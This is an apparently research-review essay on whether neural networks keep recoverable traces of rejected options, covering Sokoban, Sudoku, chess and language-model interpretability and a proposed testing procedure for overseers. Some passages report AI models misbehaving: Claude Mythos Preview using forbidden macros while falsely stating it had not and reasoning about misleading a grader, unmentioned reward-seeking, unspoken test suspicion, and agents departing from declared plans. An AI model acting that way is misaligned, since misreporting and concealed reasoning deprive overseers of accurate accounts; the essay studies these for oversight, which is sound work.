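Here x and x_next are the activations before and after the placement, and S runs over the cell's row, column and box. The edit made the digit appear to be already there, and the network's top choice changed in 99 per cent of cases. When the researchers made the edit in layer 3 or 4, the new choice was still a legal move about three quarters of the time, so the edit redirected the network more often than it disrupted its play.

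The contrast with HRM is partly due to the different tests. Rodrigues and Kang removed a signal, but a network with a second copy can still work without it. Kniazev and Fijalkow inserted a false signal and checked its effect on the exact move it should prevent. A fairer comparison would insert a false violation into HRM and check whether HRM replaces the affected digit.

In this transformer, an overseer could read both that a digit is excluded and why, for example because the cell's row already contains it. Sudoku solvers record the same kind of reason in an eliminating explanation. But the probes don't show whether the blocking digit was printed, deduced or guessed, so they don't separate permanent exclusions from those that hold only under a guess. An excluded digit may also never have been an option the network considered, since a printed digit can rule it out before the network's first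 move.

As the grid filled up, the exact accuracy of the original row, column and box probes fell towards zero, although the information was still there. The probes still ranked present digits above absent ones perfectly, but the cut-off they had learned on emptier boards no longer worked. An overseer who relied on the fixed probes would have wrongly concluded that the network had lost track of the board.

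Guesses are easier to follow because Kniazev and Fijalkow's training sequences mark where each guess begins and where a failed branch ends. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) describes another network that writes out its search. When a guess leaves some cell with no possible digit, the network writes a "dead end" marker and tries another value in the cell where it guessed. The failed guess stays in the output, where anyone can check it against the rules. The output doesn't record candidates that the network excludes without guessing, so finding those still requires access to its activations.

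## Whether language models keep a record of options they did not choose

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every token, each layer computes a list of activations, and a mechanism called *attention* lets later tokens draw on the activations at earlier ones. Nothing the model writes later can change those earlier activations. If the model represents an option at one token and then writes something else, the original activations stay as they were, whereas the Sokoban network overwrites its hidden state at every tick. An overseer can also recompute the activations later, as with the Sokoban network.

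This record lasts longer than the Sokoban network's, but it is harder to read. In Sokoban, researchers could use the grid and the four push directions to work out where to look and what to look for. A language model has no such grid. Its options may be words, arguments or actions, and nobody can list them all in advance. An option may also appear in one layer and fade in the next while the model processes a single token, before it has written anything.

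The model's output assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it includes the immediate alternatives to each word. But an option for the end of a sentence, or for an action several steps away, may not appear in those probabilities.

### Information about a second correct route

One way to avoid an open-ended list of options is to train a model on a task where the options are known. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths. Each prompt lists the connections between numbered points in random order, and the model has to write a path from point 1 to point 2. The prompt always contains two correct routes and at least one decoy, which starts at point 1 and has the same length but never reaches point 2. The routes share no intermediate points, and each has two in short problems and four in long ones.

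The researchers asked whether the model's activations, before it wrote its answer, contained information about the correct route that it did not go on to write. A short prompt produces about 590,000 activations, too many to compare directly. They therefore trained a second network to compress the activations into one of 256 codes, from which a decoder tried to rebuild them. For short problems, they turned each route into a code in a similar way. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

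I(A; B) = Σ_a Σ_b p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall.

In a much smaller example, the activations have only two codes, X and Y, and the unchosen route goes through either point 5 or point 7. Each code and each route occurs half the time. If X always goes with 5 and Y with 7, both pairs have a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.25 if codes and routes were unrelated. Each pair contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 bits, so the total is 1 bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If codes and routes are unrelated, the total is 0. The total is about 0.19 bits if the code matches the route in 75 per cent of prompts, and about 0.03 bits if it matches in 60 per cent.

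Using only problems that the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the mutual information for the unchosen correct route by that for the decoy. The table shows this ratio for ordinary training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, and for training in which it also learns to predict the token after that.

| Training | Short: ratio | Short: solved | Long: ratio | Long: solved |
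|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Two tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the activations contained more information about the unchosen correct route than about the decoy. But a modest difference can produce a high ratio. In the small example, the ratio is about 6.5 when a code matches the unchosen route 75 per cent of the time and the decoy 60 per cent of the time.

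The drop from 7.60 to 1.45 is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from a change of method. For long problems, the researchers calculated the mutual information for each point on a route and took the average, instead of compressing whole routes into codes. They also used only some of the model's layers.

Mutual information is an average over many prompts, so it can't show what the model represented on any one of them. In the example with 75 per cent, the code indicates the wrong route in a quarter of prompts, and the figure of 0.19 bits doesn't identify which ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say the method captures only aggregate behaviour.

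Finding information about a route in the activations also doesn't show that the model weighed that route. In training, either correct route could be the target answer, so a model does best by giving the first steps of both similar probabilities. It needs information about both routes to do this, even if it never compares them. The model might also work backwards from point 2, whose neighbours lie on the correct routes and not on the decoys. In short problems, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first, which fits working backwards.

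Both correct routes work, so the unchosen one could at most have been outcompeted. A model might have to refute the decoy, but the study uses the decoy as its baseline. Mutual information could be low either because the model never represented the decoy or because it followed the decoy to its dead end and then dropped it.

### Candidate rhymes

A study of rhyming poetry comes closer to showing specific alternatives in a single run. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model from 30 million *features*, units that each tend to respond to one concept. In this substitute, they traced which features influenced which others, then tested the results by changing features in the original model.

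Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. The earlier words in the line changed as well as the last one, so the features influenced how the model built the line. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

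"Habit" is a good example of an unchosen option because the model represented it before writing the line and could use it when "rabbit" was unavailable. Its activation at the line break remains after the model writes "rabbit", so an overseer could recover it later. It is closest to an outcompeted option, but the evidence of competition is weaker than in Sokoban, where researchers watched the representation of one route weaken as another strengthened and found the connections responsible. Both words may have stayed active, with the stronger one shaping the line, in which case the trace is evidence of an alternative but not of suppression.

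Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, their substitute model may lack the relevant features, or the original model may not always plan. They also describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes, and report that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Most open models seem to handle rhyme differently. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. In the larger ones, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B was substantially affected, with up to 63 per cent of its new lines switching to the other rhyme. In the others, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this had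 almost no effect, but replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. Most of the models therefore did not use the information that the probes had found at the line break.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traced how Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights find a rhyme. Near the end of the second line, the model attends to the end of the first line, where features for a sound such as "-ayed" are active. Similar features then become active in the second line and lead to a rhyming word. In constraint satisfaction terms, the model stores the rule and not the domain (the set of candidate words), much as Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku transformer stored the digits in each row, column and box. The model may therefore never represent most of the words that would have fitted the rhyme, in which case there would be no record of them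 to recover.

In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for specific upcoming words, such as a feature for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". These could be local plans for short phrases.

A model's size does not fully explain where it keeps a rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing activations at the line break can alter the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing every layer's activations at the line break produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation. An overseer therefore can't assume that a method for finding alternatives in one model will find any in another.

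### Natural language autoencoders

Looking for "habit" is easy once someone has thought of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one model to describe another's activations in ordinary English, so researchers don't need a list of options to look for.

A *natural language autoencoder* uses three copies of the same language model. The first is the *target*, which stays fixed and supplies the activations, h. The second, the *verbaliser*, takes the activations from one token in one layer and writes a short explanation, z. The third, the *reconstructor*, sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average squared error between the originals and the reconstruction, R(z):

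L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would attend to in a passage, and trained the verbaliser on the resulting summaries. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned to make better use of those explanations. The pair went from reproducing 30–40 per cent of the variation in the activations to reproducing 60–80 per cent.

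This training does not directly reward true explanations, so the researchers tested the explanations on facts they could check, such as a user's occupation where the text implied it. The explanations became more informative during training. The researchers also tested whether changing an explanation could change behaviour. The explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break of the carrot poem repeatedly mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the explanation. They then rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

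In another test, an automated auditor without access to a model's training data tried to find the hidden motivation of that model, which researchers had trained to misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it could use the explanations, and in under 3 per cent with other tools.

The explanations also contain invented details. One explanation of the carrot poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed about the same during training. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no equivalent record for checking a claim that the model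 considered an option.

The method also misses things. In one safety test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations for tokens right next to those words did not mention the suspicion. Each autoencoder also reads only one layer, and in the audit, one trained on a later layer missed a concept that was readable in an earlier layer. The absence of an option from an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model never represented it.

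### Cases that resemble a rejected option

The closest thing to a model weighing an option and dropping it comes from a small experiment with Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations show it "weighing both odd and even responses without having committed to either".

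When the researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty and changed the activations accordingly, the model gave more odd numbers. This is good evidence that the explanations captured information about the reward that affected the answer. It does not test whether the model had weighed an odd number, because the edit changed the incentive and not the representation of either option. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

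Another case is better supported by a second method. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis of its features found that when it wrote the final answer, it attended to both its earlier result and the tool's result, but more strongly to the earlier one. The feature for "ends in 91" outcompeted the feature for "ends in 92".

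This shows two stored options and what decided between them, and both options remained in the activations at earlier tokens. But the rejected option was already visible in the tool's output, so an overseer could have found it without the activations. The analysis also doesn't show that the model rejected 492 because 492 was wrong, since a mistaken earlier answer with a stronger signal might have been chosen in the same way.

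None of these published cases shows an option that appears only in the activations, loses strength because of an identified obstacle or rival, and can still be recovered afterwards. The Sokoban experiments established the first two properties for some routes. Language models store earlier activations, which makes recovery easier, but researchers have not yet demonstrated it together with the other two properties.

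### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Each written token commits the model to one word. Some experimental models skip the words and pass vectors of numbers from one step to the next. In a method called Coconut, the model's last hidden state becomes its next input. In Soft Thinking, the next input is an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

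e = Σ_k p_k e_k

Here e_k is the vector for token k and p_k is its probability. If the model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to one word and 40 per cent to another, the next input combines both words' vectors.

In principle, one vector could hold several branches of reasoning at once, which researchers call *superposition*. Nobody could read the branches as text, but a probe might recover those that did not lead to the answer. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) says Coconut demonstrated this kind of parallel search.

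*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that a language model can keep a record of options it did not choose. Its model searches a network of linked points. At each step, the paper compared the model's hidden vector with the vector for every point. Points that the search could have reached by then matched much better than more distant ones, and the points it had only just reached matched best. The vector therefore held a set of possibilities, including points off the route to the answer.

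In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether three kinds of model represent several possible next steps at once, and found that only those trained from scratch to reason in hidden vectors do. In a two-layer model of this kind, the vectors represented both the correct next step and other possible ones, and removing the hidden steps reduced accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent.

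They then tested ordinary language models that they had fine-tuned with Coconut. Removing the hidden steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point across four models. In the model they examined most closely, the final answer was already dominant at the first hidden step. The model had apparently learned to find the answer while reading the question and then copy it from step to step. Its hidden steps contained no sign of discarded branches, although the task was supposed to require exploring several.

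Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Soft Thinking in QwQ-32B by comparing the activations produced by each blended input with those produced by the single most probable token. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, and they conclude that the model collapses the blend to one interpretation. However, the blends were, on average, already close to a single token. Their average entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, was 0.18, about the same as for a mixture with 95.5 per cent of one word and 4.5 per cent of another. The more even blends were often between prepositions or punctuation marks, not competing solutions. The result shows that Soft Thinking rarely carries rival solutions in practice, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do with an even mixture of two.

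The two sides therefore agree about small models trained from scratch and disagree mostly about larger, pretrained ones. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that after a different kind of training, each hidden state in its models supported an average of three or four solution paths to arithmetic problems. This could reflect real parallel reasoning, but different solutions to the same problem may also share numbers and intermediate results, so one vector could appear to support several paths without representing them as alternatives.

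Even if a vector holds several branches, a branch may disappear from later vectors without having been refuted. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, the newest points always stand out most, so older ones fade as the search continues, whether or not they led anywhere. The earlier vectors would still contain them, but neither side in the dispute has reported a separate signal for a dead end.

### Written reasoning as a record

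When a model reasons in words, it may write down an option it rejected and the reason for rejecting it. The office agent from the introduction might write that it could delete the record of its mistake but lacks permission, and an overseer could read this without a probe. The Sudoku network that marks its dead ends keeps a similar record, but those marks can be checked against the rules of the puzzle, and there are usually no fixed rules for checking a language model's stated reasons.

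A model's explanations of its own reasoning can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its activations showed a different method, in which one set of features estimated the approximate sum while another computed its last digit. The model had learned to add and to explain addition under different training pressures, and nothing had forced the two to match. Its explanation of why it rejected an option could be inaccurate for the same reason.

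Written reasoning is also incomplete. During training, researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's explanations contained reasoning about how to mislead a grader that appeared nowhere in the model's own text.

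The widest comparison concerns whether a model represents its situation as a test. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for destructive actions during coding, it found signs of this in the explanations 16 per cent of the time, although the model never mentioned it in writing. The rate was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations. It was above 5 per cent in ten of 16 evaluations, and seven of those ten had no written mention of it.

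These rates depend on explanations that can invent or omit things, so they are better for comparing situations than for estimating how much is missing. The researchers also tested the measure itself. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower it, and changing activations associated with being tested moved it in the expected direction. These results are good evidence that written reasoning is incomplete, but they concern unspoken suspicions. The share of rejected options that go unwritten could be higher or lower.

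An agent may not follow the plan it writes. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then carry out tasks such as repairing software and using websites. A program checked whether the agents completed the planned steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between. On three of the four sets of tasks, they did so in 12 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model and task. On the fourth, they did so in 42 to 68 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the lower end of the first range as 22 per cent, but its detailed results include the 12 per cent figure.

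Agents followed longer plans less often. On the software tasks, one model kept to 48 per cent of its shortest plans but only 4 per cent of those with more than ten steps. Some departures may have been sensible responses to what the agent found while working. An overseer can spot an abandoned plan by comparing the agent's text with its actions, but may find no explanation for the change.

Developers can make the record more complete by requiring the system to write down its options. In one design that Oota and colleagues tested, the agent writes several candidate plans, tries each one separately, and has a judge choose the best result by a set of criteria. The log can keep the losing candidates along with their results. Of these language-model systems, this one comes closest to keeping a record like a constraint solver's, but it covers only the options that the model wrote down.

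## How to test a claim that an option was considered and rejected

The claim that a network considered a route and rejected it because of a wall has three parts: the network represented the route, it then dropped the route from its plan, and the wall caused it to do so. Evidence for one part may not support the others, so the procedure below tests all three. It combines methods from several lines of research and is not an established protocol.

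1. List the candidate options before looking at the activations. This prevents the tester from fitting a story to the recording afterwards.
2. Record the activations at every tick, so that the test doesn't miss an option that appeared only briefly.
3. Decode the options, and run the same decoder on controls. This rules out the possibility that the decoder, the input or the layout of the level supplied the answer.
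4. Remove the suspected cause and check whether the option returns. This rules out a coincidence between the obstacle and the fall.
5. Measure the decoder's errors on cases with known answers, and report them. This shows how often a report of a rejected option is likely to be wrong.

### Listing the options and recording every tick

The 20-by-20 Sokoban level is a good test case because Taufeeque and colleagues have already done part of the work. The network first planned a push down at D1. After the path hit a wall at D3, the network switched to a push to the right.

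Before looking at the activations, a tester would write down both pushes and a prediction for each. The activation for the push down at D1 should rise first, then fall after the activation at D3 turns negative. The activation for the push to the right should rise after that. The tester also has to decide how large a fall counts as a rejection. When Taufeeque and colleagues searched 512 levels for similar cases, they looked for path activations that fell by more than half in a single step.

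The list should include some decoys, which are routes that walls block from the start. They need careful selection because the network sometimes builds routes that cannot work, including the short route in the introduction. A good decoy fails at its first square, for example because the first push would drive the box into a wall.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for often treating hypotheses about networks as conclusions, and cite convincing interpretations that later proved false. Writing down predictions before running the test is one safeguard. Sharkey and colleagues also note that a probe can find only concepts its makers were already looking for. The test therefore cannot detect a route that nobody listed. In Sokoban, a program could list every reasonably short route from each box to each target. For a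 language model, natural language autoencoders could suggest options to add, but no list would be complete.

The recording should start before the options appear. On this level, the first ten steps take 30 ticks and cover the whole sequence, from the first path segments to the valid route. Bush and colleagues decoded some of their levels tick by tick, which is how they found a route that lasted only one tick.

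### Controls for the decoder

A probe can score well because it is good at learning patterns, even if the network doesn't represent the fact in question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a standard check, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and calculate

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

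Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Sokoban probe labels 97 per cent of squares correctly, but the correct label for 90 per cent of them is "never". A probe trained on shuffled labels could reach about 90 per cent by always answering "never". The selectivity, which is the difference between the two accuracies, is then only 7 points.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels by moving whole label sequences from one example to another. On a task with two equally common answers, its control probes averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes scored almost 100 per cent. In Sokoban, the equivalent would be swapping the labels of whole games. The labels would still form connected routes but no longer match the activations.

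The next control is to run the same probes on an untrained network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used probes to read properties of 32,054 molecules from a network trained to design them, then repeated the test on the same architecture with random weights. For every property, the untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one. On drug-likeness, the two scores were 0.581 and 0.586. The probes were therefore mostly reading information that passes through such a network even without training.

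An untrained Sokoban network's activations would still carry the positions of walls, boxes and targets. If a decoder finds rejected routes in those activations, it is inferring them from the level's layout rather than from a plan. Bush and colleagues partly controlled for this by training probes on the raw board, and those probes improved significantly when they could also see the eight neighbouring squares. An untrained network is a harder comparison because its random kernels mix information from a much wider area.

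*Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether language models have seen benchmark questions in training, compares its probe, as a control, with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences alone. For Sokoban, the equivalent could be a program that is given only the level and predicts which routes the network will consider, perhaps by favouring short, straight ones. These predictions might be quite accurate, so a decoder's output counts as evidence about the network's activations only if it is more accurate still.

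The decoys test the final output. If the decoder reports them about as often as the real candidates, its reports are weak evidence of what the network considered.

Path channels can be read without training a probe, but someone still has to decide what each channel means. Taufeeque and colleagues compared an automatic labelling method with their own labels, and the method identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent. A tester should therefore fix the labels on one set of levels and run the test on another.

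### Removing the suspected cause

Taufeeque and colleagues made the activations at the wall near D3 positive, and the network kept the failed branch. A fuller test would also remove the wall from the board itself, cut the connections between the box-down and box-right channels, and, as a sham, change the activations at a wall that the path never touches. If the sham also saves the branch, the original result may come from disturbing the network rather than from the wall at D3.

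The table shows what each kind of option should do.

| Option | Obstacle removed | Rival suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | returns | stays low |
| Outcompeted | stays low | returns |
| Unrepresented | may appear for the first time | may appear for the first time |

Timing matters because the two pushes at D1 swap roles. At first, the push to the right should behave like an outcompeted option, rising if the tester suppresses the push down. By step 5, the push down should behave like a refuted option.

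The last row shows why an intervention also needs a recording. In some of the levels where Bush and colleagues removed a wall, the network adopted the new route with no sign of having considered it before. An option that appears after an intervention counts as returning only if an earlier recording contains it.

The explanation may still be correct even if the option doesn't return. In the other levels, the plan stayed the same. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. On the 20-by-20 level, the push to the right could keep the push down suppressed even after the wall had gone. The tester should therefore intervene before the push to the right takes over, or suppress that push during the intervention.

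A tester might also try to erase the network's information about an obstacle by removing the direction a probe has found. *Refit the Probe* warns that removing a single direction does not test whether the network needs the information. The network may hold a second copy, as the Sudoku networks might. The tester can check by training a new probe after the removal. If the new probe can still read the obstacle, the erasure was incomplete.

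### Cases with known answers

To measure a decoder's errors, researchers need cases where they know what the network considered. Labels based on the agent's later moves don't work for this, because they mark most squares on an abandoned route as "never".

The most certain method is to build a network whose algorithm is already known. Sharkey and colleagues describe tools that turn simple programs into network weights. A small search program converted this way would consider and prune known options at known times. But a decoder that works on such a network may fail on a trained one, which is messier. The Sokoban network, for example, spreads each mechanism over many irregular kernels.

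A tester could also train a network to follow a known search. The Sudoku transformer of Kniazev and Fijalkow, for example, marks its guesses and failed branches in its output. The tester could then check whether the decoder can identify the failed guesses using only activations from before the network writes the failure marker, since with later activations the decoder could simply detect the marker.

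However, a network that imitates a search may not make decisions the way the search does. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) trained transformers on solvers' full histories. The decision to continue or backtrack should have depended only on the puzzle's current state, but the transformers also relied on the path the search had taken to reach it. The markers are therefore reliable evidence of which guess the network abandoned, but weaker evidence of why it abandoned that guess.

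Changing a level partway through makes it clearer why a network rejected a route. Bush and colleagues did this by adding walls across planned routes. But they relied on their probe to show that each route had been in the plan, so using their method to test the probe would be circular.

To check that an agent had planned a route before a wall blocked it, a tester can copy the game just before adding the wall and let the copy continue without it. If the agent starts along the route at once in the copy, its behaviour shows that the route was in the plan. For comparison, the tester would also add walls in places that block nothing. Routes confirmed this way were leading plans, which are probably easier to decode than a route that lasts for one tick, so the resulting error rates may be too low.

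### When most reports are false alarms

Even a decoder with low error rates can be wrong most of the time when it reports something rare. Suppose a tester lists 10,000 options, and the network considered 2 per cent of them. If the decoder detects 90 per cent of those and wrongly reports 5 per cent of the rest, it produces 180 correct reports and 490 wrong ones.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
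|---|---|---|---|
| Considered | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not considered | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 reports are correct, or about 27 per cent. In general, if b is the share of options that the network considered, s is the share of those that the decoder catches, and f is its false-alarm rate, then

share of reports that are correct = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

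The false-alarm rate matters most here because it applies to 9,800 options. Cutting it from 5 to 0.5 per cent would leave 49 false alarms and raise the share of correct reports from 27 to about 79 per cent. Catching every considered option instead would raise that share only to 29 per cent.

Interventions can also help. Suppose the tester removes the suspected cause of the rejection in all 670 reported cases. If the option returns in 85 per cent of the true cases and seems to return in 5 per cent of the false ones, that leaves 153 true cases and about 25 false ones, so about 86 per cent of the remaining reports are correct. The gain would be smaller if whatever misled the decoder also affected the intervention.

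These figures depend heavily on the 2 per cent share, which nobody has measured for any of the networks discussed so far. A tester who doesn't know the share should report results for several plausible values.

### Why silence proves little

If the decoder catches 90 per cent of every kind of option the network considers, then the network considered only 20 of the 9,330 unreported options in this example, or about 0.2 per cent. On that assumption, an unreported option was probably not considered. If the network stores some options in a form the decoder cannot read, the decoder misses all of them, and the lack of a report is no evidence about whether the network considered them.

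In 2024, researchers tried to decode the future states that a network might represent while planning. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from the network's first encoding of it, then applied the decoder to later activations. This can work only if the network represents future states in much the same format as its input.

The researchers first tried the method on Conway's Game of Life, in which fixed rules turn the cells of a grid on or off at each step. A recurrent network saw the starting grid and predicted how many cells would be on a few steps later. The decoded grids resembled the true intermediate grids, with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.93 across versions of the task. But the researchers had made decoding easier by also training the network to count the cells in the starting grid, which encouraged it to use one format throughout.

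The researchers then applied the method to an AlphaZero-style chess network. The decoder often produced the current position with pieces added or removed, apparently at random. For some layers it produced legal queen moves, but not consistently. They concluded that either the network was not searching or their method had failed to detect the search.

Other methods have found evidence of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) looked for future moves at the squares where they would begin or end, rather than trying to decode whole boards. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy, and interventions showed that the squares involved had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025)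 found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers several lines of play.

Leela is probably not the network from the earlier attempt, so these results don't prove that the earlier network was planning. But they show that a chess network can represent future moves without storing future board positions, and the earlier decoder would have missed those moves. *Excess Separability* points out that, in general, a simple probe finding nothing shows only that such a probe can't read the fact at the place where the researchers looked.

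### Whether the reason was valid

An option can pass every step of the procedure and still have been a good one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found examples in Leela by reading off the move the network would have chosen at each layer if the later layers had added nothing. In some puzzles with a single clearly winning move, a middle layer chose that move but the final output did not. They call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved.

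The winning move usually involved a sacrifice, and in about two thirds of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek suspected that the later layers had a learned preference for safe play. When they pushed the activations against that preference, the network chose the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Most of the winning moves were checks or captures, so a push towards aggressive play might have favoured them even if something else had originally suppressed them.

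In the terms used for Sokoban, the winning moves were outcompeted, and the rejection was a mistake. A separate output of the same network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97 per cent of these puzzles that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the chosen one.

A separate program would catch such a mistake in a solver's proof log, because it checks each deduction against the rules. Activations can show that an option weakened and what weakened it, but not whether the reason was valid. On the 20-by-20 level, anyone can see that a box cannot pass through the wall at D3. If the reason were less obvious, a tester could translate it into a statement about the puzzle and give that to a solver. The solver could prove that the route is impossible, but the tester would still need the intervention to show that the network dropped the route for that reason.

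### Systems that log their branches

Developers could avoid much of this work by building systems that record the options they consider. In an explicit *tree search*, a program lists possible next steps, scores them with a neural network, and selects which to explore. It can log every possible step, its score and any rule that removed it. The log shows exactly why the program dropped a step, but the score may be a poor guide to that step's value.

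*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model scores possible next cities in 24 route-planning problems with 50 cities each. When the best next city was not the nearest one, it ranked only about fifth, even after 16 scores for each candidate were averaged. Keeping the four highest-scoring candidates would have discarded it in 64.4 per cent of these cases. Averaging didn't improve its rank because the errors were mostly consistent biases, not random noise.

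Their remedy is to set the pruning threshold using past searches:

1. Run the search on a set of practice tasks without the new pruning rule, and log every group of candidates with their scores.
2. Afterwards, use a checker to find the valid candidates, meaning those that led to a solution.
3. In each group that contains a valid candidate, subtract the score of the best valid candidate from the highest score in the group. Keep the largest of these gaps for each task.
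4. Sort the gaps from n tasks and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. This is the threshold.
5. In later searches, prune only candidates whose scores are further below the leader than the threshold.

With 39 practice tasks, for example, the threshold is the 38th smallest gap, or the second largest. In one of their examples, a player must make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. Three first steps score 82, 80 and 76, but only the last leads to a solution (8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24). Keeping only the top two would discard that step, while any threshold of at least 6 would keep it.

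If new tasks resemble the practice tasks, the threshold has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping a valid candidate in every group that had one. This guarantee covers only the groups that the original search would have met, and pruning can lead the search to new ones. In tests with pruning switched on, a valid path still survived in about 97 per cent of cases in the number game and almost 100 per cent in a block-stacking task.

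The guarantee also doesn't apply to individual branches. It can hold even if a pruned branch would have led to a solution, perhaps a better one, as long as another valid candidate survived. Changing the scoring model, the search program or the type of task requires a new threshold. The log therefore records all of the program's pruning, with a known overall risk, but unlike a proof log it doesn't show that each removal was correct.

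### Computation that the log misses

The main objection to relying on logs is that the neural network inside the search may still consider and drop options that never reach the log. Leela, for example, normally runs inside a tree search, where the network's preferences influence which moves the program explores. In a forgotten puzzle, the log might show that the search spent little time on the winning move, but not that a middle layer had preferred that move or that later layers had overruled it.

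A log can also contain branches that had no effect on the decision. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the branches that language models wrote out while playing four-in-a-row. The language models explored some lines several moves deep, but a simple model that ignored those deeper positions best explained their choices.

Supporters of explicit search can reply that a program, not the network, decides what to do with the branches. If the program can act only on candidates in its log, a tester doesn't have to guess which ones affected the choice. The tester can delete a branch, rerun the decision and see whether the result changes. The activation test is also easier to run, because the hidden computation is limited to separate calls to the network, each with a known input and a short list of candidates.

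How much this limits the hidden computation depends on the network. Leela's network plays strong chess without any search and can look several moves ahead in a single call, so a log covers only part of its planning, and overseers would still need to test the activations. If a small network only scores simple steps, the log would cover most of the planning.

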